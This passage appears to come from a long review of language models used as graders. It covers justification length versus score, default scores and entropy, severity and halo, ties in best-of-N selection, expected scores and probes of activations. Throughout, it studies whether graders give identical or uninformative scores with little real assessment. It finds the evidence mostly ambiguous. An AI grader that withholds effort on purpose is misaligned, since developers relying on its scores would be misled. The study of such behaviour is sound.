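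The best evidence about graders that give very low scores comes from older models. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* tested ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and Llama 2 on school essays. On 1,783 argumentative essays scored from 1 to 6, ChatGPT's average score was 1.90, while the two human raters averaged 4.26 and 4.27. On 1,569 narrative essays with a maximum of 15 points, ChatGPT averaged 2.07 and the humans averaged about 8.

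ChatGPT tended to write longer explanations when it gave higher scores. The correlation between score and the number of tokens in the explanation was 0.45 for the argumentative essays and 0.30 for the narrative ones. For Llama 2, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.30. Wang and colleagues found the opposite, as one would expect if each additional fault made the explanation longer.

One possible reason is that these graders rarely gave scores above the lower part of the scale. ChatGPT gave half or more of the argumentative essays a 1 or a 2, and Llama 2 never gave one more than a 4. Suppose explanations are shortest at the bottom of the scale, get longer towards the middle, and then get shorter again towards the top. Length would then correlate positively with score for these graders, and negatively for Wang and colleagues' graders, which mostly gave scores from the middle upwards.

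Another possibility is that better essays were longer and gave the grader more to discuss. This is plausible for Llama 2, whose scores had correlations of 0.66 and 0.45 with essay length. It is less plausible for ChatGPT, whose correlations were 0.20 and 0.00.

The explanations also did not list faults very thoroughly. About 87% of ChatGPT's explanations for the argumentative essays did not mention spelling, although a spell-checker found an average of eight misspelled words in each of the essays they covered. ChatGPT could therefore give an essay a 2 and write a short general criticism, however many errors the essay contained. More faults make an explanation longer only if the grader lists them, as the translation prompt requires.

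*Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) found no meaningful relationship between the length of language models' feedback to university students and the students' grades. The models' feedback averaged between 23 and 28 words. Instructors averaged 59 words, with a range from 2 to 314, and wrote slightly more to students with higher grades (r = 0.17).

The models and the instructors also gave different feedback to the weakest students, those who scored from 0 to 2. The models suggested improvements in 60% to 77% of this feedback, and the instructors in only 3.3%. The models included praise in about half of these cases and kept nearly the same tone for every grade, whereas the instructors were mildly negative. The instructors' lack of suggestions may help explain why they write less to students with low grades. They may be making less effort, or the answers may contain little to discuss.

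### How two patterns produce the same correlation

These studies found negative, positive and near-zero correlations, and a single pattern of lengths could produce all three. For example, a grader using a scale from 1 to 5 might write the shortest explanations for scores of 1 and 5.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 20 | 60 | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| Share of items, even case | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
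| Share of items, generous case | 5% | 10% | 15% | 30% | 40% |

If all five scores are equally common, the correlation r between length and score is exactly 0, because the rise in length from a score of 1 to a score of 3 cancels out the equal fall from 3 to 5. The grader writes more than four times as much for a 3 as for a 1 or a 5, but anyone who saw only the correlation would conclude that length had nothing to do with the score.

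In the generous case, the grader gives a 4 or a 5 to 70% of items, so the falling half of the pattern counts for much more than the rising half. The average score is 3.9 and the average length 46.5 words. The average of score multiplied by length is 165.5. Subtracting the product of the two averages gives the covariance, which measures how far the two quantities move together:

165.5 − (3.9 × 46.5) = −15.85

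The standard deviations are about 1.18 for the score and 25.9 for the length. Dividing the covariance by both gives the correlation:

r = −15.85 / (1.18 × 25.9) ≈ −0.52

The grader writes as much for each score as before. The correlation has changed from 0 to −0.52 only because high scores have become more common. If the shares are reversed, so that 40% of items get a 1 and 5% get a 5, the correlation becomes +0.52.

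The calculation assumes that every justification has the average length for its score, but actual lengths vary among items with the same score, which brings r closer to 0. This variation also makes it harder to tell patterns apart from r. A grader that wrote 100 words for a 1 and 20 fewer for each higher score would have an r of −1 if it always kept to those lengths, but with enough variation its r would also be −0.52.

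Most graders give high scores much more often than low ones, so a negative correlation between score and length is expected both from a grader that writes more when it has more faults to list and from one that writes little at both ends of the scale. The correlation of −0.474 for o3-mini on translations fits either pattern.

The correlation between score and length can also miss short justifications for a default score in the middle of the scale. Suppose a grader using a scale of 1 to 5 gives 60% of items a 3, with 20-word justifications, and divides the rest equally among the other four scores, with 60-word justifications. The lengths are symmetrical around 3, so r is 0. This grader still fits the first premise, because it writes its shortest justifications for the score it gives most often.

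The average length of the justifications at each score would show which of these patterns a grader follows, and anyone with the scores and the texts could calculate it. No study published by early December 2026 appears to report these averages for graders' justifications. The averages would not show the cause of the pattern, since justifications can be short at both ends of the scale whether or not the grader makes less effort there.

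## Default scores and why they pile up

The link between short justifications and default scores matters only if graders have default scores. The modal share, which is the fraction of scores equal to the grader's most common score, measures how concentrated the scores are. Entropy also measures concentration, but it depends on how the remaining scores are spread as well.

### Measuring concentration

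If pᵢ is the share of items that receive score i, the two measures are:

modal share = the largest pᵢ

entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy (H) is measured in bits, and a score that no item receives adds nothing to it. On a scale from 1 to 5, H ranges from 0, when every item gets the same score, to 2.32, when all five scores are equally common.

Suppose two graders each mark the same 100 essays:

| Grader | 1s | 2s | 3s | 4s | 5s | Modal share | Entropy |
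|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 10 | 60% | 1.77 bits |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.97 bits |

For grader A, the 4s contribute 0.6 × 0.737 and each of the other four scores contributes 0.1 × 3.322, so the entropy H is 1.77 bits. For grader B, it is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.97 bits. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally common scores that would have the same entropy. This is about 3.4 for A and just under 2 for B, so B in effect uses a two-point scale, even though both graders give their most common score 60% of the time.

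Neither measure depends on which score is most common. Grader B's figures would be the same if it gave 60 essays a 1 and 40 a 5. It therefore helps to distinguish scores that bunch near the top, bunch towards the middle, or are nearly all one value. Researchers have found all three patterns, mostly with prompts that allowed little or no explanation. Their results show that graders have default scores, but not what kind of justification goes with them.

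### Bunching near the top

Kim and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini score the same 2,284 of its own answers on several scales other than 0 to 5. The criteria in the prompt were always correctness, completeness and quality, and only the lowest and highest possible scores changed.

| Range | Most common score | Modal share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5 | 78.9% |
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 82.1% |
| 6 to 7 | 7 | 77.9% |
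| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% |
| 0.74 to 8.74 | 8.74 | 25.6% |

The modal share (the share of scores equal to the most common score) ranged from 25.6% to 82.1% across scales, with the same grader and answers. A modal share therefore describes a grader on a particular scale.

On the range from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini mostly gave 7.0, which is only 80% of the way up. Anyone who converted the scores to percentages would wrongly conclude that the typical answer had got worse. A bias toward whole numbers can't explain all the default scores, because on other ranges the most common score was 4.6 or 8.74.

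The language of the instructions also affected how often GPT-5-mini gave the maximum score. On a range from 0.74 to 1.48, it gave English answers the maximum 33.9% of the time with English instructions, 14.3% with Chinese and 38.7% with Japanese.

Many of GPT-5-mini's answers may have deserved full marks. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used solutions that clearly differed in quality. Each of its 70 research-level mathematics problems had one solution by an expert and nine by language models, five of which were wrong. Four graders scored the solutions from 1 to 10.

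Two versions of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model family, used much of the scale. Scores from two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models clustered near 10, especially those from the larger model. Son and colleagues show this in a histogram without percentages and interpret the clustering as overconfidence.

The crowding does not seem to come from hasty grading. The Qwen graders averaged 12,153 and 10,352 tokens per judgment, compared with 2,906 and 5,610 for the GPT-OSS graders. All four had instructions to work through the problem themselves, check each step and write a detailed analysis before giving a score. A long analysis can still miss an error, and both Qwen graders scored 53% of the wrong solutions above their own average for the same problem. Failed attempts to check the mathematics would explain this at least as well as a lack of effort.

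### Bunching towards the middle

The Clock Drawing Test is a screening test for cognitive impairment. Patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, gave 597 of these drawings to several language models that can read images. They chose 100 drawings for each reference score except 0, which had 97, so a perfectly accurate grader would have a modal share of 17%.

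GPT-5 gave a score of 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a score of 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only 3 of the 100 best drawings a 5. Zhang and colleagues call this a central tendency effect. But the scores piled up at 1 and 4 rather than 2 or 3, so the models avoided the ends of the scale more than they favored the middle.

Some errors towards the centre are unavoidable, because a grader that misjudges a perfect drawing can only score it too low. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model they trained on drawings scored by people. GPT-5 erred towards the centre on 34.0% of the drawings, and the trained model did so on 25.6%. GPT-5 also had a larger average grading error (0.67 points against 0.52), so part of the gap may just reflect more errors overall.

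GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 that deserved a 5. Zhang and colleagues argue that the 26 show it could use the top score, and conclude that it had a habit of avoiding the extremes and did not simply fail to see the difference. But if GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart and was merely reluctant to give a 5, most of its 5s should have gone to the better group. At this end of the scale, the figures look more like a failure to see the difference.

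The argument is stronger at the bottom of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 0 to 35% of the drawings that deserved it, and to only two that deserved a 1. It could evidently recognise some of the worst drawings, but it gave a 0 only to the clearest cases.

### One nearly constant value

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared scores from 33 grader set-ups with human ratings of 4,501 AI-written responses to workplace tasks. Workers with experience in the relevant occupations rated the responses from 1 (needs complete rework) to 9 (superior quality without edits), with 7 meaning just good enough to use as it stood.

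Llama-3.3-70B gave nearly every response an 8. It scored 97.9% of them at 7 or above, while workers scored 61.1% that high. Lyu and Thompson also found that when workers rated two responses to the same task differently, Llama did so in only 5.1% of cases. Two independent scores would match the other 94.9% of the time if each had roughly a 97.4% chance of being an 8, since 0.974² ≈ 0.949.

When Llama gave the two responses in a pair different scores, it agreed with the workers about which was better 63.1% of the time, so its rare departures from 8 carried some information. But with ties counted as half right, its accuracy over all the pairs was 50.7%, barely above chance. Comparing responses directly might still separate those that a grader scores alike.

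Other models behaved very differently when they scored the same responses one at a time. GPT-OSS-120B gave different scores in 53.1% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 86% of the responses lower than the worker had, and gave only 3.0% of them a 7 or more. So the responses and the scale alone can't explain Llama's constant 8. Llama may have filled in the form mechanically because the prompt asked for 35 survey answers, including the overall rating, in a single reply, but the other models were given the same form.

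A nearly constant score can also appear or disappear when the prompt changes. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied the reasons people gave for their forecasts of world events. GPT-4o scored each explanation on sixty patterns of reasoning, giving 0 for no evidence of a pattern, 1 for some and 2 for clear evidence. On a random sample of 500 explanations, the researchers compared a prompt that listed all sixty patterns with prompts that each listed one.

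One pattern was a mismatch between the forecast and the explanation. When the prompt listed only this pattern, GPT-4o scored 497 of the 500 explanations as 2, so the scores had an entropy of less than 0.06 bits. Another pattern was an error in turning the explanation into a probability, such as writing that an event had a small chance and then forecasting a high one. For this pattern, GPT-4o scored 473 explanations as 2.

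These pile-ups did not occur when the prompt listed all sixty patterns. GPT-4o scored the full collection of 55,463 explanations with this longer prompt, and it found the second kind of error in fewer than 1% of them and judged that nearly all the forecasts matched their explanations. That is hard to reconcile with the shorter prompt's scores, which rated 497 of 500 forecasts as clearly not matching.

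Karvetski and colleagues suggest that the related patterns helped GPT-4o work out what each one meant. When GPT-4o considered each pattern alone, only three of the sixty had clearly anomalous scores. A narrower task does not always lead to better grading, though it did in Wang and colleagues' study of literature reviews, where GPT-4o agreed better with human assessors when it marked each criterion separately.

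### Severity and halo

A grader's scores can also pile up because it is consistently harsh or lenient. Suppose 100 essays include 20 that deserve each score from 1 to 5, and a grader takes two points off every essay but can't go below 1. It will give 60 essays a 1, 20 a 2 and 20 a 3. Its modal share will be 60% instead of 20%, even if it read every essay closely.

Researchers who study human marking call this tendency severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured it in 12 graders, using 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam and 1,400 American school essays. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any scores.

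On the Brazilian exam, scored from 0 to 1,000, the graders differed in severity by up to 219 points. On the American essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient graders was 15% to 33% of the score range, while the two trained human raters differed by about 1%. The graders' gap is partly larger because there were more of them, and the extremes of a larger group tend to be further apart. On a measure that allows for this, the graders still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters.

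The graders' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56 and did not reflect these differences, because subtracting the same number of points from every essay does not change a correlation. Severity also differed between the older and newer models in all five comparisons, by as much as 133 points. A default score measured today may therefore change when the provider replaces the model.

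Several of Sunkavalli's hypotheses failed:

- Correcting for severity did not reliably change which graders agreed best with humans. The largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement measure, far below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance.
- Sunkavalli expected new versions to change in severity while agreeing with humans as well as before, which would make the change hard to notice. In four of the five comparisons, agreement changed too.
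- Averaging repeated scores made them more stable, but did not generally make them as accurate as a second trained human's.

The audit also measured halo, which occurs when one overall impression influences the score for every criterion. On the Brazilian exam, which has five criteria, a grader that scores an essay's argument highly may also score its grammar too generously. This resembles a survey respondent giving the same rating to a whole series of items. Sunkavalli estimated halo from the correlations that remained between a grader's scores on different criteria after a statistical model accounted for essay quality and the grader's severity.

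The planned analysis compared the graders' halo on the Brazilian essays with human raters' halo on some of the American ones, and suggested that the graders were at or above the top of the human range. But the two exams use different criteria, so Sunkavalli also compared graders and humans on the same exam. There, no grader showed more halo than the higher of the two human raters. So there is no good evidence that these graders show more halo than trained people. Scoring each criterion in a separate request halved the graders' halo.

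### Weighing the explanations

The simplest explanation for a default score is that the items are alike. This probably explains some of GPT-5-mini's 5s. Kim and colleagues converted its scores to percentages, and the averages ranged from 70.7 for competition mathematics to 97.4 for a set of open-ended requests. The model also separated right from wrong answers well on two sets of hard questions, with an AUROC of 0.913. So a grader can give the top mark to four-fifths of its items and still respond to differences between them. Similarity can't explain the pile-ups in the clock drawings or the research mathematics, because the researchers in those studies deliberately included both good and bad work.

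The scale clearly matters, as GPT-5-mini shows by giving 7.0 more often than 7.2, but it may affect only where the scores fall. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini use six different scales to score eight models' answers to two sets of questions. The average scores changed, but the models ranked in the same order on every scale.

Scores may also pile up because the prompt lacks anchors, which are descriptions or examples of what a particular score means. Kim and colleagues compared a prompt that only listed the permitted scores with one that told GPT-5-mini to give the maximum to a fully correct answer and the minimum to a completely incorrect one. On the range from 6.2 to 7.2, the anchored prompt raised the share of maximum scores from 72.4% to 95.4% for a set of mathematics problems, and from 3.0% to 24.2% for the open-ended requests. Anchoring made the scores for the mathematics problems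 more concentrated, presumably because most of the answers were right.

Anchors also helped with the clock drawings, though unevenly. Zhang and colleagues added 30 scored examples to the prompt, five for each score. GPT-5 then correctly scored 52% of the drawings that deserved a 5, up from 22%, but only 41% of those that deserved a 0, up from 35%. Yet Llama's constant 8 occurred with a prompt that described all nine scores, and the Qwen graders' rubric also explained what each part of the scale meant. Anchors can therefore reduce some pile-ups, but a lack of anchors can't be the only cause.

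The way a model turns its probabilities into a score may concentrate scores further. Developers often set a grader's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, so that it always returns the most probable score. Suppose a grader assigns one response a 40% probability of an 8 and a 35% probability of a 7, and assigns a better response 60% and 10%. It will print an 8 for both, and the difference in its probabilities will be lost.

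Lyu and Thompson found a pattern that fits this explanation. They trained a small Qwen model on workers' ratings, 49.7% of which were 8s or 9s. When the model scored new responses one at a time at zero temperature, it gave 89.8% of them an 8 or a 9 and never gave a 7. Lyu and Thompson note that the training or the prompt could also have contributed.

The remaining possibility is that the grader made no real assessment. Llama's 8s and GPT-4o's 497 identical scores are the most suspicious cases, because the scores barely depended on the text. GPT-4o was capable of better, since it scored the same explanations more plausibly with a longer prompt. But it may have misread the isolated question and then carefully applied that misreading to every explanation. Lyu and Thompson tested Llama with only one prompt, so their results can't show whether it didn't assess the responses or couldn't.

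### Identical scores with and without an assessment

You can't tell from a high modal share whether a grader assessed the texts, because modal share depends only on the scores, not on how well they match the texts. Suppose 80 of 100 essays deserve a 5 and 20 deserve a 3. A careful grader who gives each essay the score it deserves will have the same modal share (80%) and entropy (0.72 bits) as one who reads nothing and assigns eighty 5s and twenty 3s at random.

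We can tell the two graders apart only by comparing their scores with the essays. The careful grader is right every time, while the careless one is right for about 68% of the essays, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Mutual information measures how much we can learn from the scores about what the essays deserve. It is 0.72 bits for the careful grader and, on average over many essays, practically 0 for the careless one.

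The mutual information between the scores and the texts can't exceed the entropy of the scores, so low-entropy scores can't reveal much about the texts. Llama's 8s are a poor measure of the workplace responses even if Llama analyzed each one at length.

A low modal share doesn't prove that a grader is careful either. A grader that ignores the text and picks a score from 1 to 5 uniformly at random will have a modal share near 20% and almost the highest possible entropy.

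The forecasting study shows how misleading the modal share can be. When GPT-4o looked only for errors in turning explanations into probabilities, it gave 473 of 500 explanations a 2, a modal share of 94.6%. When it looked for all sixty patterns, it gave more than 99% of explanations a 0 for this pattern. The second set of scores is more believable despite its higher modal share, since few forecasters are likely to write that an event is improbable and then give it a high probability.

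## Whether the grader can tell apart items it scores alike

A grader that gives two essays a 4 may have failed to detect the difference between them, or it may have detected the difference and still given both the same score. The fourth premise, that the grader could have done better, holds only in the second case. If no method gets the grader to separate the two essays, the identical scores suggest inability, however short the justifications are. To test for this, researchers have tried asking the grader to choose between the texts, reading the probabilities behind its scores, and reading its internal activations.

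### Asking the grader to choose

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) studied best-of-N selection, a common use of graders. A developer generates several answers to one prompt, has a grader score them and keeps the one with the highest score. If the top answers tie, the developer has to pick one at random.

Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, each with four answers from versions of Meta's Llama. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. The grading prompt asked for a single whole number with no explanation, so the study has no justifications to measure. The reference scores came with the dataset, and Landesberg treats them as a stand-in for true quality.

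GPT-5 used about 20 of the 101 possible scores and gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same prompt. The reference scores tied on 16.1% of pairs. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared GPT-5's top score, so picking the top-scored answer nearly always meant choosing at random among tied answers. Always picking the best answer would have given the largest possible improvement over random choice, and picking by GPT-5's scores gave 21.0% of that improvement.

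GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, which is the usual check on a grader, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from GPT-5 giving higher scores on prompts that had better answers.

Landesberg then showed GPT-5 both answers at once for 7,000 pairs. It could choose A, B or a tie, but the prompt allowed a tie only if the answers were indistinguishable. Ties fell from 59.8% of these pairs to 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 had given both answers the same score although the reference preferred one of them. When it compared the answers in these pairs directly, it chose one 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

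When GPT-5 saw both answers, its accuracy at ordering them rose from 66.3% for pairs with similar reference scores to 94.1% for pairs with very different ones. Inability to tell answers apart is therefore a poor explanation for the ties between answers of very different quality, but a better one for many of the close pairs.

The ties arose mainly because GPT-5 gave similar answers the same few scores. Landesberg blames them largely on the small number of values GPT-5 used, but two scores drawn independently from 20 equally common values would match only 5% of the time. In Landesberg's own simulation, restricting a noisy grader to 20 levels reduced the achieved improvement only from 57.6% to 54.9%. Tie rates also varied across models. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 tied on 24.8% of pairs, while four graders from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI tied on 55% to 61%.

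*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a similar gap for scores at the ends of the scale. Two graders judged descriptions of a lander in a reinforcement learning task where the true reward was known. The stronger grader gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, and half of the pairs it scored tied. When it ranked the descriptions in groups, only 2.7% of pairs tied. It ranked slightly more accurately than the weaker grader but scored slightly less accurately, because its scores were polarised. On pairs with nearly equal rewards, both graders were close to chance whether they scored or compared.

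Direct comparison doesn't always lead to better choices. In a smaller trial, Landesberg had graders compare all six pairs among four answers. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12.3% of the possible improvement by comparing pairs and 26.2% by scoring each answer alone. For GPT-5 the figures were 68.6% and 79.8%, and the comparisons used about twice as many tokens. GPT-5's trial had only 40 prompts, and its 79.8% is hard to compare with the 21.0% in the main study because it is so much higher.

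### Expected scores

A comparison changes the task, but a developer can also look for differences in how the grader scored each item alone. At zero temperature the grader prints only its most probable score, whereas the expected score uses the probabilities of all the permitted scores:

E = Σ s × p(s)

Here s is a possible score and p(s) is its probability, rescaled so that the probabilities of the permitted scores add up to 1. Suppose a grader assigns these probabilities to two answers:

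| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Printed score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.3 |

For answer A, the sum is 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.10 = 3.7. For answer B, it is 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.40 = 4.3. Both answers get a 4, but the grader's next most likely score was 3 for answer A and 5 for answer B.

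These leanings often match human preferences. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tested graders on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. When GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 9 without explanations, it tied on 17% of pairs, and the expected score was higher for the better answer in 72% of those ties. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B tied on 35% of pairs, and its expected scores were right in 69% of them.

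Widening the scale to 1 to 99 did not have the same effect. A grader can still print the same few scores when many more are available. On the wider scale, GPT-4o's printed scores tied on 20% of pairs, slightly more than before, and Llama's tied on 24%.

Over all RewardBench pairs, with ties counted as half right, expected scores raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Across four models and several ways of asking, the probability-weighted average output beat the most probable output in 92 of 120 cases.

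*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found similar gains on ten collections of pairs, but with an important exception:

| Grader | Accuracy on pairs, printed score | Accuracy on pairs, expected score | Correlation with ratings, printed | Correlation with ratings, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
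| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

For the first three graders, expected scores helped choose between two answers but hardly changed the correlation with reference ratings of single answers. That makes sense if they mostly add information about small differences, which decide close pairs but matter little across thousands of varied answers. Qwen3 14B's expected scores were clearly worse than its printed ones, so a grader's probabilities do not always reliably show what it can distinguish.

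*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) reduced conflicts between a grader's scores and its own direct comparisons by having the grader use a 100-point scale, calculating the expected score and converting it back to the original 5-point scale. With Llama-3.1-70B, the share of pairs in conflict fell from 23.32% to 14.89%. Using expected scores on the 5-point scale reduced it to 17.08%, and using the 100-point scale without expected scores reduced it to 17.94%.

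Breaking ties in any way, even at random, would have produced some of this improvement. Wang, Song and colleagues count a pair as a conflict if the scores tie but the comparison has a winner, so random tie-breaking would remove about half of these conflicts without adding any information about quality. A tie-breaker can also favor the wrong answer. When Landesberg adjusted five graders' scores using the length of each answer, some ties disappeared, but the scores agreed with the reference on which answer was better 3.7 percentage points less often.

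If a provider hides the probabilities, a developer can approximate the expected score by averaging repeated scores for the same answer. In a trial with 500 prompts, Landesberg found that averaging five scores reduced ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so breaking the ties did little to improve the choice of answer.

Expected scores bear more directly on laziness than comparisons do, because the grader is given only one answer and no extra help. If expected scores correctly separate two answers that both got a 4, the grader had detected something relevant before it printed either score, and the difference was lost when the output became a single number. This is evidence that the grader made some assessment, though it may have been shallow. Long or neatly formatted answers are often better, so a grader that leaned towards a 5 for those features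 alone could still separate the answers correctly.

### How written reasoning narrows the distribution

Asking a grader for an explanation before its score can remove some of the information that expected scores rely on. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared prompts with and without a brief explanation first. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probability distribution over scores from 1 to 9 averaged about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.5.

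The likely reason is that writing an explanation commits the model to one line of reasoning. Suppose a grader gives equal probability to a 3 and a 5 for the student who wrote that chlorophyll absorbs green light, so its expected score is 4. If it has to explain first, it may write that the student got the light wrong, which makes a 3 almost certain, or that the student correctly named chlorophyll, which makes a 5 almost certain. In both cases nearly all the probability goes to one score, but which score depends on the explanation the model happened to write.

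Removing the explanation raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 percentage points across four models with expected scores, but by only 1.4 points with the most probable score. The gain was mostly in the three small models. GPT-4o gained 0.6 points with expected scores, and its printed scores were slightly more accurate with an explanation (85.1% against 84.0%). The researchers tried only one explanation prompt in each setting, so other prompts might narrow the probabilities less.

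A high probability on a score of 4 after a long explanation is weak evidence that the case was clear, because writing the explanation can itself narrow the range of likely scores. This narrowing can't occur in a grader that gives its score first.

### Reading the grader's internal activations

A grader computes its probabilities in its last step, and information can be lost before then. As the model processes a text, each layer produces a large set of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these activations, such as which of two answers people preferred. Training a probe requires examples labelled by people but doesn't change the grader.

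Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained probes on 50 graders whose internal workings researchers can inspect. They used the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the answer that looks better on the surface is the worse one. The graders' own verdicts, averaged over both orders of the answers, were right 45.6% of the time, worse than guessing, while the probes were right 84.6% of the time.

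Much of that gap could come from length, because preferring the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time on this benchmark. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training the probe. The probe was then right 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on randomly shuffled labels, so the activations contained information about human preferences beyond these features.

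Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish between information that a probe can decode, information that influences the grader's verdict, and information that the grader actually used to reach it. The probes establish only the first, so a successful probe doesn't show that the grader knew the right answer and failed to give it. To test the second, the researchers edited the activations of 41 graders as the graders ran, which changed the verdicts. They do not claim to have shown the third.

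The probe also has an advantage over the grader because it has learned from labelled examples what people prefer on that benchmark. A grader's activations might represent that an answer ignores part of the question without the grader marking the answer down for it. The probe can learn from the labels that people tend to like such answers less.

The advantage disappeared in the setting closest to score laziness, where graders scored one answer at a time against a rubric. On two collections in Indian languages, each with 80 human scores for comparison, using probes changed the average correlation with those scores by +0.017 and −0.053. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this, because a grader that sees only one answer can't be biased by which of two answers is longer or comes first. The samples are small, but they give no reason to think that probes can recover a better assessment than the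 graders' rubric scores.

The probes in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* also score one answer at a time, with mixed results. For Qwen3 14B, a probe recovered some differences that the model's probabilities had obscured, reaching an average accuracy of 0.78 on pairs, compared with 0.74 for printed scores and 0.64 for expected scores. But its correlation with ratings of single answers was 0.48, below the 0.53 for printed scores.

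### Whether the grader withheld effort

In Landesberg's main result, GPT-5 gave two answers the same score and then correctly picked the better one. This doesn't prove laziness, because GPT-5 had more information when it compared the answers, so it might not have been able to score them differently. Suppose one student writes that chlorophyll reflects green light, and another adds that it absorbs red and blue. A grader without a detailed rubric might reasonably give the first answer full marks on its own, but would easily notice the omission after seeing the second.

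Choosing between two answers is also a different task from scoring them. The grader only has to find a difference between them, whereas giving one an 82 and the other an 85 in separate prompts requires a consistent standard for what an 82 is, because the grader can't see the other answer. Landesberg's comparison prompt also discouraged ties, which a grader that sees one answer at a time can't detect.

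*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* helps separate these effects because it includes a condition in which the grader sees both answers but still scores each one. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench without explanations. The probability columns use expected scores or, when the grader chose between the answers, the probability of each choice.

| Task | GPT-4o, most probable output | GPT-4o, probabilities | Llama-3.1-8B, most probable output | Llama-3.1-8B, probabilities |
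|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each answer alone | 84.0% | 88.0% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Score both answers together | 87.4% | 87.6% | 75.2% | 76.8% |
| Choose the better answer | 89.7% | 90.5% | 58.9% | 68.6% |

When GPT-4o saw one answer at a time, its printed scores were 5.7 points less accurate than its choices between two answers. Having it score both answers together closed 3.4 points of that gap, though part of this gain may come from averaging over the two orders of the answers, which can break ties. Expected scores for answers seen alone were slightly more accurate still, at 88.0%. So for GPT-4o, not seeing the second answer or losing information by printing a whole number can explain most of the gap, without assuming that it tried harder when it had to choose.

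Llama-3.1-8B was much worse at comparing answers directly than at scoring them separately. Tested only with direct comparisons, it would have seemed unable to distinguish answers that its separate scores often put in the right order. A grader that fails one test may therefore still be able to tell the answers apart, and passing a comparison isn't enough to show that it scored lazily.

A better test of laziness is to have the same grader reason at more length about the same answers. Landesberg ran a small test of this kind on 300 prompts. Telling the grader to think step by step before scoring increased its output from 6 tokens to 287, but accuracy fell from 39% to 35%. The drop may be due to chance, and a different instruction might have worked better. Still, accuracy should have risen if the grader had been skipping an assessment it could easily have made.

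## Whether the justification shows how the score was reached

The second premise in the case against terse scores, that a short justification shows the grader did little assessment, holds only if writing the justification was part of the assessment. If a grader settles on a 3 and then writes a sentence to go with it, we can't tell from the sentence's length how much work went into the score.

### What the output order rules out

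Let x be the prompt, including the text to be graded, s the score and j the justification. A grader that gives the score first works out two probabilities in this order, where the bar means "given":

P(s | x), then P(j | x, s)

A grader that explains first works them out like this:

P(j | x), then P(s | x, j)

In the first case, the justification doesn't affect the probability of the score, which would be the same if the developer cut off the output right after the score.

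A justification written after the score can still give the real reason for it, even though it didn't influence the score. While processing the biology answer, the model may detect the student's mistake about light, and this may lead to both the 3 and the sentence about green light. But a model that gives nearly everything a 3 could write the same sentence, because after giving the score it only has to find something in the answer that would lose marks.

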